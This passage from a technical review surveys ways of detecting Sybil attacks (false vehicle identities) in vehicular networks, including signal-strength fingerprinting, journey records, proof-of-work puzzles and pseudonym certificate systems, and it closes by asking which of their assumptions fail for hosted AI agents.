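The larger problem is that signal strength is a poor measure of distance. Yao and colleagues parked two cars about 140 metres apart on a campus and recorded 6,000 beacons in each of two ten-minute sessions on the same afternoon. The average strength was −76.9 dBm in one session and −72.5 dBm in the other. The standard model for empty space converts these averages into distances of 281.5 and 171.2 metres. A model that includes ground reflection gives 263.9 and 205.8 metres.

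Neither car had moved, and the averages differed by only 4.3 dB, but decibels are logarithmic, so that difference multiplied the estimated distance by 1.64. Recording more beacons would not have helped, because the error came from a change in radio conditions, not random noise.

Conditions also vary from place to place. Yao and colleagues fitted γ to measurements at distances of up to 100 or 200 metres and got 1.66 on the campus, 1.89 in a rural area and 2.56 in a city. With these values, a signal that is 35 dB weaker than it was at one metre has travelled about 128 metres on the campus but only 23 metres in the city. A car would need to know which value applied to its street.

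In INTERLOC, cars continually measure how signals fade in different directions. Each observer uses the measurement for the sender's direction to estimate the sender's distance, then draws a circle around itself with that radius. The sender is suspect if it claims to be outside the area the circles enclose. In simulations where attackers misstated their positions by about ten metres, Garip and colleagues found that INTERLOC detected them about twice as well as Xiao, Yu and Gao's method.

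They also argue that it never accuses an honest car, because interference can only make the estimated distance too long. That seems too strong, because an honest car with a more powerful radio than the formula assumes will appear closer than it is. The observers also learn the local conditions from positions that other cars advertise, which may be false.

Any check that compares a car's claimed position with an estimate has to allow some gap between the two. Allowing a larger gap rejects fewer honest cars but lets more liars through. Yan and Malaney (2013), in *Location Verification Systems in Emerging Wireless Networks*, explain why the best compromise is hard to find. The statistically ideal test compares the probability of the measurements if the sender is honest with their probability if it is lying. The second probability depends on the attacker's true position and behavior, which the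 verifier doesn't know.

### Comparing readings from several receivers

A receiver doesn't need to know where two identities are to work out that they are in the same place. A signalprint is the list of strengths at which several receivers hear one transmission. Ignoring noise, it follows the model

**s** = **h** + p**1**

where **s** is the list of readings, **h** describes the paths from the sender to each receiver, p is the transmit power and **1** is a list of ones. Changing the power therefore raises or lowers every reading by the same number of decibels. Suppose three receivers hear three identities at these strengths, in dBm:

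| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity A | −60 | −72 | −65 |
| Identity B | −66 | −78 | −71 |
| Identity C | −66 | −70 | −80 |

B is 6 dB weaker than A at every receiver, as it would be if one radio sent A's messages at four times the power of B's. C is as strong as B at the first receiver but not at the others, so C is somewhere else. This comparison doesn't require a map or a value of γ.

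Real readings are noisy, so the differences between A and B might be 6, 7 and 5 dB. The test subtracts the average difference from each and measures the length of what is left. For A and B, that leaves 0, 1 and −1, with a length of √2, or about 1.4 dB. For A and C, the length is about 12 dB. In *The Mason Test*, Liu, Bild and colleagues (2014) used a threshold of 3.6 dB for three receivers.

Signalprints can distinguish devices that are very close together, because reflections make their signal paths differ even over short distances. Liu and colleagues say the devices must be at least half a wavelength apart, which is 6.25 centimetres for ordinary Wi-Fi and would be about 2.5 centimetres at the 5.9 GHz used by vehicles. According to earlier work they cite, signalprints from trusted receivers can expose at least 99.9 per cent of false identities while accepting at least 95 per cent of honest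 ones.

### The Mason test

Without trusted receivers, participants have to rely on readings from neighbours who may be lying. The Mason test, which Liu and colleagues built for phones and other Wi-Fi devices, works because some false readings are much harder to fabricate than others.

An attacker can easily make two of its own identities look separate by inventing almost any readings, but making two honest devices look like one is much harder because each participant trusts the readings it took itself. If a participant heard A 6 dB louder than C, a liar would have to report exactly that difference without knowing it. Liu and colleagues measured signals between phones carried by eleven students for fifteen hours and found that readings varied with a standard deviation of about 7.3 dB, which makes guessing unreliable.

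The test runs as follows:

1. One device invites its neighbours to take part, with a limit of, for example, 400 identities.
2. Each identity contributes to a random number that sets the order of transmissions. It then has to broadcast whenever its turn comes, about 14 times in all, and within 10 milliseconds of each request.
3. Everyone publishes a cryptographic hash of their readings before revealing the readings themselves, so a liar can't wait to see the honest values.
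4. Each participant forms several small groups of neighbours, works out which identities look false according to each group's readings, and chooses one of these classifications.

Liu and colleagues offer two rules for the final choice. The simpler one picks the classification that marks the most identities as false. A correct classification is almost certain to be among the candidates, and if it is, the rule accepts no more false identities than the number of real devices it wrongly rejects. Suppose there are 40 false identities. The correct classification marks all 40, so the chosen one must mark at least 40. If two of those are honest devices, at least 38 are false identities, so at most two false identities are accepted.

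An attacker who guesses well can still get false identities accepted. Liu and colleagues calculated that the best possible attacker would account for 5 to 20 per cent of the accepted identities when there were more than ten honest devices, and 20 to 50 per cent when there were fewer.

The other rule chooses the classification that becomes consistent after excluding the fewest participants. True readings all lead to the same classification, apart from noise, whereas lies tend to contradict the readings of honest devices that the liar failed to discredit. The test must therefore exclude those honest devices to make a false classification consistent, and the attackers' real devices to make the correct one consistent.

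This rule requires honest devices to outnumber the attackers' physical devices by enough to allow for successful guesses. The number of false identities hardly matters, so an attacker with one phone and 160 names still counts as one device. When there were at least 1.6 times as many honest devices as lying ones (counting one extra liar), the calculated share of false identities among those accepted was below one in a million.

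That figure comes from a model of the attacker's guesses and does not account for everything that can go wrong in a real room. Liu and colleagues also ran the test on phones carried by eleven people, with one attacker presenting between 4 and 160 false identities.

| Setting | False identities rejected | Honest identities accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First office | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| Second office | 100% | 87.7% |
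| Crowded cafeteria | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Outdoors in the cold | 95.9% | 61.1% |

Liu and colleagues consider it enough to reject most of the false identities, because most protocols only need an honest majority. The cafeteria result suggests otherwise. At those rates, an attacker with 160 false identities would get about 14 accepted, alongside about nine out of ten honest participants, and would win a vote. (The published rates are averages over attacks of different sizes, so the rate for 160 identities may differ.)

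Most of the wrongly rejected honest devices were moving. An attacker could defeat signalprints by moving its phone between messages, so the test rejects any identity whose signal strength varies too much over its 14 broadcasts. To pass under several names, an attacker would have to return a phone to within about 6 centimetres and 3 degrees of each earlier position, within milliseconds. But many of the outdoor participants failed this check because they walked around to stay warm. The test therefore can't be used unchanged in traffic, where nearly every honest participant is moving.

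*Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to use signalprints with moving robots and without neighbours' reports. The researchers attached small battery-free tags to a single-antenna robot. The tags take turns reflecting incoming signals, and the strength of each reflection depends on where the sender is relative to that tag. This gives the robot several readings of its own, and it can record how they change as the sender moves.

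Their system also deals with attackers who share a pool of false identities and swap them between radios at every transmission. The swapping prevents any two false identities from following the same path for long, but if there are more identities than radios, some must share a radio at any moment. The system therefore records how close each identity is to its nearest match at each transmission, even if the match keeps changing. In tests with real robots, it detected 96.1 per cent of fake robots and wrongly rejected 5.7 per cent of genuine ones.

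### Comparing signals over time

A car can listen from only one position at a time, but that position keeps changing relative to the sender. As the cars move, buildings, trees and other vehicles make the signal rise and fall in a pattern that depends on the path between them. Bouassida, Guette and colleagues (2009) used such variations in *Sybil Nodes Detection based on Received Signal Strength Variations within VANETs* to let a car check its neighbours independently. Yao and colleagues' method, Voiceprint, compares the whole patterns, much as a speech system compares voice recordings.

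The car listens for 20 seconds and, at ten beacons a second, collects up to 200 readings for each identity. It then subtracts the average from each series and divides by three times the standard deviation. This step removes any constant difference in power, so an attacker gains nothing by sending one identity's beacons at a constant 23 dBm and another's at a constant 17 dBm.

The next step has to allow for lost beacons. If one series is 1, 2, 5, 2 and the other has lost its second reading and is 1, 5, 2, a comparison in strict order pairs the 2 with the 5 and the 5 with the 2. Dynamic time warping instead stretches the series to find the best alignment. For the i-th reading x of one series and the j-th reading y of the other, it calculates

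D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

and the last value is the distance between the two series. In the example, it matches both the 1 and the 2 in the longer series to the 1 in the shorter one, and the total distance is only 1. Yao and colleagues used a faster approximation that takes about 0.2 milliseconds per pair, so a car with 80 neighbours can compare all 3,160 pairs in about 630 milliseconds.

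Finally, the car rescales the distances so that the closest pair scores 0 and the most distant scores 1, and flags every pair that scores below a threshold. The threshold is 0.0483 plus 0.00054 times the number of vehicles per kilometre. It rises with traffic density because heavy traffic causes more lost beacons and makes the series from a single radio less alike.

Because of this rescaling, the closest pair always scores 0, which is below the threshold. The method as published will therefore flag at least one pair of identities even if every car is honest. A fixed scale for the distances would avoid this, but it would need a new threshold.

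The field test could not reveal this problem, because an attacker was present throughout. Yao and colleagues drove four cars around a campus, a rural area, a city and a motorway for 82 minutes in total. One car broadcast as itself and as two false cars, at three different power levels. An honest car stayed as close beside it as possible, and the other two drove ahead and behind. Voiceprint detected the false identities in all 83 rounds and wrongly flagged an honest car once, which Yao and colleagues report as a false-alarm rate of 0.95 per cent.

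The false alarm happened at a red light. The honest car had stopped 3.8 metres from the attacker, and the car doing the check was about 195 metres away, at the limit of its radio's range. Because no car was moving, both signals were nearly constant and looked the same. Yao and colleagues suggest waiting for several rounds before accusing any car, which would help at a traffic light but less in a long queue. The method's difficulty with stationary cars matters because the classic attack is to fake a traffic jam.

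Simulations of a four-lane motorway tested denser traffic, with up to 100 vehicles per kilometre. Voiceprint detected over 90 per cent of false identities, with a false-alarm rate under 10 per cent. Yu, Xu and Xiao's cooperative method did about as well while radio conditions stayed the same, but its performance fell rapidly when they changed every 30 seconds, while Voiceprint was almost unaffected. At a false-alarm rate just under 10 per cent, a car with 80 honest neighbours could wrongly suspect seven or eight of them.

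### How attackers can avoid detection

These methods have different weaknesses, some of which follow directly from how they work.

| What the attacker does | Position estimates | Signalprints | Voiceprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each identity a different constant power | Distorts estimates that assume a known power | No effect | No effect |
| Changes power with every beacon | Distorts estimates that assume a known power | No effect | Can hide the match |
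| Uses a separate radio for each identity | Still exposes positions far from the radios | Hides the match | Hides the match if the antennas are far enough apart |
| Steers its signal in different directions | Distorts the estimate | Hides the match | Can hide the match |

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that Voiceprint fails against an attacker who keeps changing transmission power, and responded with two further papers. *Multi-channel based Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks using RSSI* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also collects readings on a second radio channel, which shortens the listening time, and looks for sudden changes in a series of readings that suggest someone is adjusting the power. *Power Control Identification* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways of varying power and trains a classifier to recognise the abnormal changes they cause. The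 researchers report that the classifier works in both simulations and road experiments.

An unexplained jump in power is weaker evidence than a match because it suggests that an identity is behaving oddly, but not which other identities come from the same radio. An attacker could also change the power gradually enough to resemble ordinary driving, although that would limit how much they could disguise.

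*Unique ID based Trust Scheme for Improved IoV Wireless Sensor Network Security* (2024) finds that a newer signal-strength scheme is still vulnerable to attackers who move or adjust their transmission power, and proposes using permanent device identifiers instead.

An attacker with separate radios is harder to counter because the signals come from different places. Voiceprint assumes that every vehicle has one radio and one antenna. In its field test it could usually distinguish cars driving about three metres apart, so antennas at the two ends of a lorry might pass as two vehicles. With signalprints, antennas a few centimetres apart could be enough.

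Position estimates, though inaccurate, can expose an attack that comparing signals would miss. Ten antennas on one lorry may look like ten transmitters, so a method that only checks whether two signals differ would accept all ten. Position estimates could show that the antennas are too close together to be ten cars spread along a 500-metre traffic jam.

The Mason test also assumes that attackers cannot steer a radio beam or control several antennas individually. An attacker who can do so can change the signal's path to each receiver without moving, and so give each identity its own signalprint. Liu and colleagues argued in 2014 that ordinary devices did not give software this control and that specialised equipment would be too expensive to deploy widely. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who has taken over many phones, but less reassuring if the attacker needs only one good radio.

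*Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* warns that an attacker who can jam signals could distort the measurements used in a check and get legitimate vehicles expelled from the network.

Voiceprint also needs each identity to last long enough to produce a pattern. In *Sybil-TraceGuard*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include an attack in which the sender takes a new pseudonym for every message, leaving only one reading under each name. They note that physical signals are sensitive to interference and that recent research has turned to the contents of beacons. Their system links identities whose reported movements are inconsistent or suspiciously related, then tries to identify the one belonging to the attacker's real vehicle. It still assumes that all the false messages come from one radio chip. Physical evidence remains relevant, and *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected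 Vehicles* (2026) argues that networks need to identify the physical signal as well as check certificates.

### Matching radio signals to visible vehicles

Modern vehicles can also use sensors to look for the cars whose radio messages they receive. Yan and Malaney describe an early method in which a car uses its radar to check a neighbour's claimed position. The car allows for errors in both the radar and the satellite positioning, and accepts the claim if the area where the radar places the neighbour overlaps the area around the claimed position.

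Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a more elaborate version for drone networks in *Seeing is Believing*. Each drone makes one list of neighbours from their radio beacons and another from its own cameras, radar and laser rangefinder. It then matches the lists by distance and speed, giving more weight to whichever varies more among the neighbours. Drones flying in formation, for example, have similar speeds, so distance gets more weight. The drone treats any radio neighbour without a match on the sensor list as false.

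Cui and colleagues used real drones to measure the sensors' errors, then simulated networks of 20 to 150 drones. Their method matched over 98 per cent of neighbours correctly. Its precision, the share of accused identities that were false, was on average 23 per cent better than that of a simple signal-strength method. The simple method could raise its precision only by missing more false identities. In one setting, 74 per cent of its accusations were correct and it found 78 per cent of the false identities. In another, 87 per cent of its accusations were correct, but it found only 66 per cent of the false identities.

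Changing power or adding radios does not help an attacker against this check, because neither puts another drone in the sky. But the check assumes that a drone can see every neighbour it can hear, and that every drone it sees has a radio. Both assumptions can fail on roads. A lorry can hide an honest car, which would then look like a false identity. An attacker could also claim the position and speed of a real car that has no radio. The camera would appear to confirm the claim, because the match shows only that a vehicle is at that position, not that it sent the message.

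### One transmitter may not mean one owner

A signalprint or Voiceprint match between two identities can show at most that their messages came from the same antenna, and even that can be wrong, as in the red light example. It doesn't prove that the identities have the same owner. A repeater that forwards messages for several honest cars would give them all the same signal, and a receiver might mistake them for one attacker.

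The absence of a match also does not show that the owners are different, since one company can own ten vans just as one firm can rent ten servers. Xu and colleagues identify only the vehicle's radio unit and deliberately do not try to identify the driver, to protect privacy. Somebody would need to know who registered the ten vans to discover that they had one owner.

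## How do travel records and certificates limit false vehicles?

A signal measurement covers a few seconds of one antenna's transmissions, and an attacker with several antennas can defeat most methods that rely on it. But a false car must also appear to make a journey that a separate car could have made. The authority that registers vehicles can further limit false cars because it decides how many names each vehicle gets.

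### Choosing the simplest explanation

The patent application *Method and apparatus for detecting and correcting malicious data* (Golle, Greene and colleagues, 2006) describes how a car can judge conflicting reports without a central authority. The car keeps a model of what is possible on a road. For example, two vehicles can't be in the same place at the same time, and few travel faster than 100 miles an hour. The car trusts its own sensors and compares every report it receives with the model. If the reports conflict, it accepts the explanation that requires the fewest dishonest vehicles.

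Suppose seven identities report a traffic jam ahead and three report a clear road. A majority vote would accept the jam report. The simplest-explanation rule instead favors the explanation with the fewest liars. If the road is blocked, three cars are lying, but if it is clear, one dishonest car could have invented the other six identities. The car therefore ignores the jam report.

The rule depends on the assumptions that attacks by a few vehicles are more common than attacks by many, and that a car can tell at least some of its neighbours apart. If the car couldn't be sure that the three cars reporting a clear road were separate, one liar might have invented those too, and the two explanations would be equally simple.

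Golle and colleagues suggest that cars could send messages by visible or infrared light, so a camera would show which vehicle sent each message. A car could then rely on neighbours it had identified to tell more distant vehicles apart. Each car would also sign its messages with a key it generated itself, so its neighbours could still recognise it after it drove out of view. They would lose track of it when it changed keys, so frequent changes protect privacy but make false reports harder to detect.

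The rule can also reject honest reports. If the seven cars reporting the jam are real but too far away to tell apart, the simplest explanation is still that one car invented the other six. An attacker who knows how cars rank explanations can also design an attack that makes a wrong explanation rank above the correct one. Golle and colleagues expect to update the ranking as attacks change. They also acknowledge that if sensors measure only distance, each attacker has a small area in which it can invent cars undetected, as long as the invented cars move plausibly.

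### Using a journey as an identity

Roadside units can provide evidence that does not depend on other drivers. In *Footprint* (2012), Chang, Qi and colleagues proposed that a car ask each roadside unit it passes for a signed message confirming that the car was there at that time. The series of messages records the car's journey, which then serves as its identity.

The units protect drivers' privacy by using a ring signature, which proves that one of the network's units signed a message without revealing which one. Anyone can tell that two messages came from the same unit, but only if the unit issued them within the same limited period. This allows journeys to be compared without tracking a car for long.

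A driver can start a new journey under a new key at any time, so one car can collect several journeys at once. To detect this, a verifier compares journeys in pairs. It attributes two journeys to different cars if they pass different roadside units at almost the same time, or if together they pass more units than one car could in the period. It treats all other pairs as suspect.

For example, suppose one identity passed unit 1 at 9:00 and unit 4 at 9:06, while another passed unit 2 at 9:02 and unit 4 at 9:06. A single car could have driven past units 1, 2 and 4 at those times, so the two identities may both belong to one car. A third identity that passed unit 9, across the city, at 9:00 must belong to a different car from the first.

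The verifier then looks for the largest group of journeys in which every pair is suspect and counts that group as one vehicle. It repeats the process with the remaining journeys. Chang and colleagues report a detection rate above 98 per cent in simulations based on the movements of 2,100 taxis in Shanghai.

But two journeys that one car could have made may belong to two honest cars, one following the other. Chang and colleagues therefore assume that vehicles move independently. The assumption is reasonable for taxis but less so for lorries in a convoy.

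*Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (Baza, Nabil and colleagues, 2019) identifies several other weaknesses. An attacker who takes over one roadside unit can produce any number of false journeys. If two units' ranges overlap, a car can get messages from both at the same moment and look like two cars. Searching for groups is also slow, taking about 26 seconds when each attacker made 28 false journeys.

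A threshold signature makes travel records harder to fake because it is valid only if at least t roadside units contribute to it. If t is three, a car's record of passing the first unit becomes valid when the car reaches the third, so an attacker would need to control three units to invent a journey.

### Adding puzzles

To make extra journeys expensive, Baza and colleagues also require the car to solve a puzzle between one roadside unit and the next. It must find a number n for which

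H(n ‖ H(T)) < K

where H is a cryptographic hash, T is the last unit's signed message, ‖ means that the two values are strung together, and K is a target. A lower target makes the puzzle harder. Each unit has a table of targets for different travel times, because a car that has driven for longer has had more time to search. A car with several false journeys has to solve a separate puzzle for each.

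The puzzles depend on luck, so the target has to be easy enough for unlucky honest cars. If a car can expect to find λ solutions in the time available, the probability that it finds at least i of them at each of j roadside units is

(Σ λᵏe^(−λ) / k!)ʲ, summed over k from i upwards

For 99 per cent of honest cars to find one solution, λ must be about 4.6. An ordinary car therefore has time to solve four or five puzzles on average, although it needs to solve only one. The formula gives these chances of completing a given number of journeys past ten units:

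| Journeys kept up at once | Same computer as an honest car | Computer twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 56% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 4 | 2% | 83% |

An attacker with an ordinary computer can therefore keep up one false journey alongside a real one more than half the time. Doubling the computer's speed makes three false journeys likely to succeed. Baza and colleagues set their targets using a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer that tried about 39,000 numbers a second, whereas a modern graphics card can try billions a second.

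In simulations of 160 vehicles around Nashville, the puzzles nonetheless raised the detection rate by up to 50 per cent over Footprint's. But Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026) point out in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* that an attacker without a powerful computer in the car can send the puzzles to a cloud server, while an honest car with a slow computer may fail to complete its own journey.

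They describe two attempts to solve this problem. Li and colleagues had each car solve a chain of puzzles and sign every solution with its secret key, so that a server without the key could not complete the chain. This seems to offer limited protection, because an attacker could give the server the key or, if hardware protects the key, have the server send each solution back to the car for signing. Rajendra and colleagues used verifiable delay functions, which reduce the advantage of a faster computer but, like the similar scheme in the first section, don't stop an attacker from running many calculations in parallel.

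### Comparing GPS records

Khan and colleagues, at the University of Dhaka, published a scheme in June 2026 that replaces puzzles with more detailed records of each journey. It works as follows:

1. Between two roadside units, the car records its GPS position and the time whenever it receives a unit's beacon. It signs the record and sends it to the next unit.
2. That unit checks that at least 90 per cent of the positions lie within a rectangle between the two units, as wide as the road. It also checks that the positions get steadily farther from the previous unit and closer to itself. If the record passes, the unit signs it. Otherwise, it reports the car to the registration authority.
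3. At the end of a fixed period, a central event manager joins each car's records into a complete journey and calculates the distance between every pair of journeys.
4. The event manager groups journeys that are unusually close together. It treats every vehicle in a group as malicious or false, and every vehicle outside the groups as honest.

The third step uses the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine two people walking along the two routes, connected by a rope. Each may stop but not turn back, and the distance between the routes is the length of the shortest rope that lets both of them finish. For the i-th point u of one journey and the j-th point v of the other, the calculation is

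F(i, j) = max(d(uᵢ, vⱼ), min[F(i−1, j), F(i−1, j−1), F(i, j−1)])

where d is the distance between two points. This resembles the dynamic time warping that Voiceprint uses on radio signals, but it keeps the largest gap instead of adding the gaps together. If one car reports positions 0, 100 and 200 metres along a road and another reports 10, 110 and 210, the distance is 10 metres. Changing the second car's middle position to 160 raises it to 60. Khan and colleagues also include time as an extra dimension, which separates cars that use the same road at different hours.

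The fourth step uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points with enough neighbours within a distance ε. Two journeys are enough to form a group, since an attacker may have only one false car. To set ε, the event manager sorts the journeys by the distance to their nearest neighbour and finds the point where the distances start to rise sharply. The schemes of Chang and Baza, by contrast, need someone to choose thresholds for each area, using data in which the false cars are already known.

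Khan and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated map of Dhaka and its surroundings. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the vehicles were malicious, each with up to ten false vehicles. With 160 to 200 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, the scheme wrongly flagged 1 to 2 per cent of honest vehicles and missed 4 to 6 per cent of malicious and false ones. Baza and colleagues' scheme, with thresholds tuned for each test, wrongly flagged 4 to 5 per cent but missed only 1 to 4 per cent. The new scheme reached its highest detection rate, 99 per cent, in a test with 40 vehicles, a fifth of them malicious.

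The error rates would probably be higher in real traffic. The map covered 875 square kilometres, so even the "dense" tests had only about one vehicle for every four square kilometres, and the vehicles drove at 80 to 90 kilometres an hour. Honest cars would rarely have followed one another, as they often do in a city, where a single close neighbour is enough for the event manager to flag both cars. Every test also included attackers. With none present, the sorted distances might still have a bend somewhere, and the event manager could flag the closest honest cars, much as Voiceprint always flags its closest pair.

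The rectangle in the second step also needs revision. As published, its sides run along lines of latitude and longitude, so an honest car on a diagonal road would leave it.

A more basic problem is that the car reports its own positions. The roadside units know when it passed each of them, but not what it did in between. Suppose two units are a kilometre apart and an attacker takes 100 seconds to drive between them. The attacker could report under one identity that it covered 800 metres in the first 40 seconds and then slowed down, and under another that it covered 200 metres in the first 60 seconds and then sped up. Both records pass the checks because they show a car that stays on the road and keeps moving towards the next unit, yet they place the two supposed cars about 670 metres apart 40 seconds into the journey.

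The event manager would probably group these records if the distance calculation gave little weight to time, because they follow the same road. If time counted heavily, the records would look like they came from two cars. The simulation doesn't show which would happen, because its false vehicles generally followed routes similar to their attackers' and did not invent different records to escape detection.

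Khan and colleagues argue that GPS makes the scheme effective even where roadside units are sparse. GPS does add detail there, but the suspected car supplies that detail and can invent positions more freely when the units are farther apart. If an attacker lies about its positions, the independent evidence is still a list of units and times, as in Footprint. Khan and colleagues list better location checks as future work.

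### Looking for patterns in beacons

Sybil-TraceGuard, the September 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, looks for inconsistencies in beacons, such as a reported speed that does not match the change in position, or several pseudonyms at exactly the same place. It does not require proof of position from roadside units. The first stage filters out ordinary traffic. The second links the remaining identities in a network if they are near each other or exchange messages, examines how they behave over several seconds, and classifies each as a normal vehicle, a false one or the attacker's real vehicle.

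Xu and colleagues tested it on four kinds of attack in a public set of simulated traffic data:

| Attack | What the attacker broadcasts | Attackers' real vehicles identified | Normal vehicles wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A regular formation of false cars, to imitate a jam | 96.9% | 0.16% |
| Random flood | Rapid messages with random movements, each under a new pseudonym | 95.5% | 0.07% |
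| Disruptive flood | Rapid copies of neighbours' messages under false names | 99.2% | 0.17% |
| Replay | Recorded journeys of real cars, followed later by random movements | 100% | 0.19% |

These false-accusation rates are far lower than those of the journey-based schemes. They also stayed below 0.2 per cent when the researchers applied the trained system to other roads and to traffic of a different density. Removing the part of the system that follows identities over time lowered the overall score on the random flood from 97 to 70 per cent.

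The comparison with the journey-based schemes is not quite fair, because Sybil-TraceGuard was trained on labelled examples of the attacks it later had to detect. In the last two attacks, the false cars copied real movements, so checks on speed and position helped little. The most informative signs were the frequency of messages and the age and activity of each identity. An attacker could try to imitate these too, by sending messages at a normal rate and keeping each false identity for a normal time.

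Another possible input was the number of pseudonyms seen under one identifier. If that identifier stays the same when a car changes pseudonym, the simulated data show which pseudonyms belong to the same car, which is what pseudonyms are meant to hide. A real receiver would not have this information, so the system might perform less well on the road.

### Why cars have several valid names

All these schemes would be less necessary if each car had only one valid certificate at a time. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the US certificate system, which deliberately gives each car several. A car frequently changes the certificate on its beacons, for example every five minutes, to make tracking difficult. If each certificate were valid for only five minutes, a car would need 2,016 a week. Instead, it gets at least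 20 that are all valid for the same week and switches between them.

Even this comes to about 1,000 certificates per car each year, or 300 billion for 300 million vehicles. The largest certificate system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, which serves payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year. But the saving makes false vehicles easier to create, because a car with 20 valid certificates can sign as 20 cars.

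*The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) notes that some proposals would give a car only one or a few pseudonyms a day. This would leave fewer pseudonyms to misuse but make drivers easier to track.

An alternative is to issue pseudonyms whose lifetimes don't overlap. This limits a car to one valid pseudonym at a time, unless it can get a separate set from each of several issuers. *Towards Deploying a Scalable & Robust Vehicular Identity and Credential Management Infrastructure* (2016) describes a way to prevent this. Before requesting pseudonyms, the car must get a ticket from the authority that knows its long-term identity. The authority records the tickets it issues, so the car can't get two sets for the same period. The car's ticket request contains only a hash of the chosen issuer's name and a random number, so the authority doesn't learn which issuer the car will use.

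Secure hardware can also enforce the limit. *SECMACE* (2017), a certificate system built on similar principles, describes the usual remedy as combining non-overlapping lifetimes with a hardware security module, a protected chip that holds the car's keys and signs under only one pseudonym at a time. SECMACE itself prevents overlaps on the issuers' side, so its limit would hold even if an owner broke into the chip.

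Hardware matters more in the US design, where issuers give each car certificates whose validity periods overlap. Brecht and colleagues assume that each car stores its keys in secure hardware, which makes them difficult to copy to another device. But this does not stop the car from using all 20 of its valid certificates at once. To prevent that, the chip would also have to limit how quickly it switches between certificates.

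### Linking pseudonyms without exposing drivers

If a car can have several valid pseudonyms, someone needs to be able to tell when it uses several at once. Zhou, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to do this without requiring vehicles to disclose their identities, in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Sybil Attacks in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*. Baza and colleagues explain that the motor vehicle department gives each car a pool of pseudonyms that all produce the same value when hashed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can hash two pseudonyms and see whether the results match.

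If every roadside unit had that key, a compromised unit could follow drivers, so the scheme uses two levels of hashing. Roadside units get coarse keys, each valid only for a short time, that hash the pseudonyms of many cars to the same value. If several pseudonyms used to report the same event share a coarse value, the unit sends them to the department, which uses a fine key to check whether they belong to one car.

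Suppose a million cars are divided evenly among 1,000 coarse values. Two unrelated cars have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a value, so five matching identities at one supposed traffic jam would be very suspicious. But the roadside unit could trace them only to a group of 1,000 cars.

This approach directly detects when several names belong to the same owner, regardless of how the car moves or what it reports in its beacons. Chang and colleagues object that it needs roadside units everywhere, which would be too expensive, and that the central department could become a bottleneck because it must examine every suspicious group.

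The US system doesn't give roadside units any such key. Each certificate instead contains a linkage value, which combines secret numbers from two separate linkage authorities. Neither authority alone can work out which certificates belong to the same car. If a separate misbehaviour authority decides to expel a car, the two linkage authorities supply the secrets needed to compute the car's current and future linkage values. Other cars can then recognise all its remaining certificates from one short entry on a revocation list, without learning the owner's name. The secrets for earlier weeks stay hidden, so the car's past journeys remain private.

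Brecht and colleagues also require different organisations to run the parts of the system, so that at least two would have to collude to track a car. This separation slows the investigation of a suspected attacker, because no single organisation can link the certificates and act immediately.

### The delay before revocation

Before other cars start to ignore an attacker, someone has to notice and report the misconduct. The misbehaviour authority then has to judge the report, identify the attacking car's certificates and publish a new list, which must then reach nearby cars. Brecht and colleagues plan to distribute lists periodically through channels such as roadside units and satellite radio. Cars with limited storage may keep only the most important entries, but must have room for at least 10,000.

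Their design leaves open how cars and the authority should detect misbehaviour. It also assumes that safety applications will only warn drivers and not control the car, so they judged that the main danger of false messages was that annoyed drivers would switch the system off. The danger is greater if cars respond automatically. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* notes that a car has about 100 milliseconds to judge a false braking alert before it can affect the car's driving, and that attackers may exploit the time revocation takes to spread.

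Even a faked traffic jam could serve an attacker's purpose within minutes, so revoking certificates can limit repeat attacks but is unlikely to stop the first one.

Revocation takes even longer to work if it applies only to the long-term credential. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* reports that there was no consensus on whether to revoke pseudonyms at all, and that standards bodies had proposed revoking only long-term credentials. An attacker whose credential was revoked could not get new pseudonyms but could keep using the old ones until they expired. Giving cars fewer pseudonyms in advance would shorten this period, but honest cars would have to contact the issuer more often.

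### Enrolment as the main limit

If nothing prevents a car from using all its valid pseudonyms at once, the number of identities available to an attacker is

registered radio units it controls × pseudonyms valid at once per unit

An attacker who has three units, each with 20 valid pseudonyms, can appear as 60 cars. If each unit can use only one pseudonym at a time, the attacker can appear as at most three.

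The first number depends on enrolment. In the US system, a device must prove it is eligible before it gets an enrolment certificate, which it later uses like a passport to request pseudonyms. Khan and colleagues note that an attacker may get extra units by stealing them from other vehicles or colluding with the registration authority. Neither ticket records nor secure chips would detect this, because each unit is genuine and may use only one name at a time. But if the attacker puts all three units in one car, they will pass the same roadside units at the same times, and comparing their journeys could expose them.

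Detection works best when enrolment has already limited the number of names. A method that misses 5 per cent of false cars will let through about one in an attack with 20 names and 100 in an attack with 2,000. Footprint lets a car claim any number of names, so it relies entirely on detection to limit them.

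## Which assumptions fail when the participant is a copy of a program?

The vehicle methods work because a car has physical properties that are hard to fake. A hosted agent, one that runs on servers and that others reach over the internet, lacks most of them.

| Assumption | True of cars? | True of hosted agents? | Consequence for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant has one body | Usually, though a car can carry extra radios | No. One server runs many agents, and one agent may use many chips | A count of machines is not a count of agents |
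| The body is in one place at a time | Yes | No. An agent's parts can run in different places | Two distant locations do not prove that there are two agents |
| Messages leave from that body | Yes, unless someone relays them | Often not. A gateway sends them | Strangers may share an address, and one agent may use several |
| Verifiers can measure the signal | Yes, within radio range | No, apart from how long replies take | Nobody can compare signal strengths |
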